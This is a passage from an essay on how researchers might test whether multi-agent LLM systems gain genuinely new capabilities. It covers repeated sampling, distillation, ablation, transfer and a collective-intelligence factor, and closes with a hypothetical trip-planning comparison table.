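*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares trained agents with their base models on four interactive tests. The trained agents stayed ahead however many attempts both were given, but their individual steps were no better. From the same position, the trained agent made the better move 47 per cent of the time in a programming task and 43 per cent of the time in a simple game. It was better at recovering from mistakes, succeeding in 51 per cent of games after the researchers inserted an error, against 39 per cent for the base model. The base model assigned a fairly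 high probability to each of the trained agent's actions, but not to the whole sequence.

Sequences like these are difficult to test by repeated sampling. If a base model makes the right choice half the time at each of 30 steps, it will complete the sequence about once in a billion attempts. In practice it will never solve the problem, even though it can take every step. Whether the trained agent has a new ability then depends on whether a long enough chain of old abilities counts as one. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the present consensus as a compromise: training makes the base model more reliable at choices it can already make, but may also produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

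To test a tree this way, researchers should give one untrained copy a check that recognises a right answer and as many attempts as it can make with the tree's total computation. The task should also fit in the copy's context window. Otherwise every attempt will fail for lack of room, and the tree's extra space will look like a new skill.

### Training one agent to replace the team

If researchers can train one agent to do what a team does (called distillation), the ability doesn't need the team at run time. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model debate problems in mathematics, medicine and other subjects. They kept the reasoning that led to the known right answer, especially when an agent had corrected a mistake of its own after criticism. They then trained single models on this reasoning, either to imitate it or to earn rewards for good individual steps.

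The single models improved by 4.8 per cent on average and did only slightly worse than the debating team. On average, they gained 4 to 6 per cent on the kind of problem they had trained on and 1 to 3 per cent on others. Increasing the number of debaters from 5 to as many as 20 slightly helped a student with 8 billion parameters, but not one with 0.6 billion, which seems to have been too small to absorb the extra material.

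It is hard to tell how much the students learned from the debate itself. In the main experiments, the debaters had 32 billion parameters and the students at most 8 billion, so a student may have gained mostly from a larger model's reasoning. Luo and colleagues also trained a student on its own solutions, and it gained 0.99 per cent on school mathematics, against 1.62 per cent for a student trained on the debate. To isolate the debate's contribution, they would need to train a student on solutions from one large model working alone with the same total computation as the debaters.

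Failure is also ambiguous, because the student may be too small. Success doesn't show that the team had only accumulated competence, because a team might find a method that none of its members could find alone and then teach it to one of them. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions outperformed its base model at every number of attempts, so distillation can pass on abilities that are new to the student.

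A stricter test would therefore combine distillation with repeated sampling. Researchers would train one copy of a model on the output of a tree built from the same model. If the trained copy then solved problems that the original could not solve in any practical number of attempts, the tree must have produced a capability that its parts lacked, even though a single copy could now use it alone.

### Removing one thing at a time

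Researchers can test a tree's organisation by ablation, scrambling the wiring while keeping the same processes and number of messages. For example, the hotel process might receive the flight process's instructions. If the tree does just as well, its organisation was not responsible for its performance.

Few researchers have done exactly this with language models. Luo and colleagues cite Yubin Kim's team as showing that disturbing a team's structure does little harm. But Kim's team found large gains and losses, which are hard to reconcile with that reading.

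*Waggle* (Zou, Zhu et al., 2026) comes closer to separating a new capability from accumulated competence by varying the rule agents use to work together. Its agents are identical, have no assigned roles, and see only their own information and messages from their neighbours. They all follow one learned rule for acting, passing on messages and committing to a conclusion. In a task where 64 agents each held a fragment of the data, they succeeded 58.2 per cent of the time. Systems with a fixed rule or with messages that did not persist succeeded about 15 per cent of the time, and more interaction did not close the gap. This suggests that how agents combine information matters a great deal, but training on examples of good decisions may also have made each agent better at its own part.

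Removing selection is the most direct way to find out what selection contributed, and it cost the Darwin Gödel Machine almost its whole gain.

Researchers can also cap the depth of a tree, or the number of turns an agent may take. Zhu and colleagues found that the advantage of trained agents shrank under a tight limit on turns, and on some tasks reversed. Such a cap can make a task impossible for any system. For example, no agent can look up a director and then the director's nationality with only one search. Zhu and colleagues therefore calculated the best possible score under each limit, and found that the trained agents' advantage disappeared even where much higher scores were possible.

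Ablations show what a performance depends on, but not whether the capability behind it is new. The million-move Towers of Hanoi run would have failed without the votes, yet it was a clear case of accumulated competence. A trained system may also fail after an ablation because it was trained with the missing feature, so researchers should retrain it without that feature before comparing it with the original.

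### New tasks, and a general factor

A tree with a new general ability should be able to use it on tasks that selection never rewarded. To test this, researchers freeze the trained system and move it to another domain. Zou and colleagues report that one learned rule, moved to new settings without retraining, kept over 96 per cent of the quality of rules specialised for each setting. Zhai and colleagues' training did not transfer to mathematics without a search tool, where the model solved 84 of 100 problems both before and after training.

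Transfer to a new domain can be misleading evidence of a new capability. The domain may be familiar from the model's original training, and some forms of accumulated competence transfer easily, such as taking a majority vote, which can help in many subjects.

A broader version of the test comes from psychology. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern in a single score, the general factor of intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for a similar factor in groups in *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups* (2010). They divided 699 people into 192 groups of two to five and gave the groups puzzles, negotiations, moral decisions and brainstorming. They then checked whether groups that did well on one task also did well on the rest.

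One factor accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation in scores. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* compares this with 30 to 50 per cent for individuals. The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because five unrelated tasks would give 20 per cent, and a correlation of about 0.29 between each pair of tasks is enough to raise that to 43 per cent.

According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, the factor predicted performance on two further tasks. Its correlation was 0.52 with performance at computerised checkers and 0.28 with performance at architectural design, so it accounted for about 27 per cent and 8 per cent of the variation. Its correlation with the members' average intelligence was only 0.15. Groups scored higher when their members took turns more equally and were better at reading emotions. If this is right,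 a group's general ability depends more on how its members interact than on how clever they are.

Critics doubt that the collective intelligence factor exists. Credé and Howardson argued that the evidence for it was insufficient, and Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. The review *g versus c*, which covers 19 samples with 1,359 groups, found that all attempts by Woolley and her co-authors to reproduce the factor succeeded, while all attempts by independent researchers failed partly or completely.

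The closest application of Woolley's approach to AI teams is the MoltBook study, in which Li and colleagues gave a group structured tasks. They tested only one society, but finding a general factor requires comparing many groups. Those groups should also be built from the same model and differ only in organisation. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found that one factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation among individual language models, partly because the tests were similar. A factor across teams made from different models might therefore only reflect which teams had the better model.

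### Three invented systems

Imagine three systems for planning trips. The first is a voting committee, in which nine copies of a model look up the same fare and the majority answer wins. The second builds a library of skills by writing short programs for dealing with booking sites and keeping those that work. Its root chooses among them.

The third is a tree that develops a new kind of subtask. Its developers trained it only on the quality of finished trips, and its original processes searched for flights, searched for hotels or wrote itineraries. During training, the root began using a new kind of process, which reorders the cities, gets new prices from the flight and hotel processes and returns the order that makes the whole trip cheapest. The table gives results that researchers might find for each system.

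| Test | Voting committee | Library of skills | Tree with a new kind of subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | None for anyone who knows the voting formula | Some, at the number of sites it can handle | Strong, until someone reads the new process's instructions |
| Prediction from parts | The formula predicts its accuracy | The quality of the programs and of the root's choices predicts its success | Trips are cheaper than the forecast |
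| Repeated sampling | One copy finds every fare within a few attempts | One copy can write any of the programs within a few attempts | One copy never finds the cheaper trips with the same total computation |
| Distillation | One copy learns to check fares more carefully | One copy learns the common skills but not the rare ones | One copy learns to compare different orders of cities |
| Scrambled wiring | No change, because the voters are interchangeable | Requests go to the wrong programs and fail | The savings disappear |
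| No selection | No change, because there was none | Broken programs fill the library | The new subtask never appears |
| Depth capped at one level | No change | No change | The new process can't ask for prices, and the savings disappear |
| Transfer | Voting also helps with other questions | It needs new programs | The same kind of process improves conference timetables |

The library's competence is accumulated, because one copy could have written any of its programs, even though the library depends on both its wiring and selection. The case for a new ability is much stronger for the tree, mainly because of the results for prediction, repeated sampling and transfer. Successful distillation doesn't weaken that case, since the copy learned the method from the tree.

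A sceptic could still object that the model had probably read travel guides, which often recommend changing the order of cities. Giving an untrained copy that advice, as the earlier check did with the allocation of nights, would show whether training had only taught the tree when to use an idea its parts already had.
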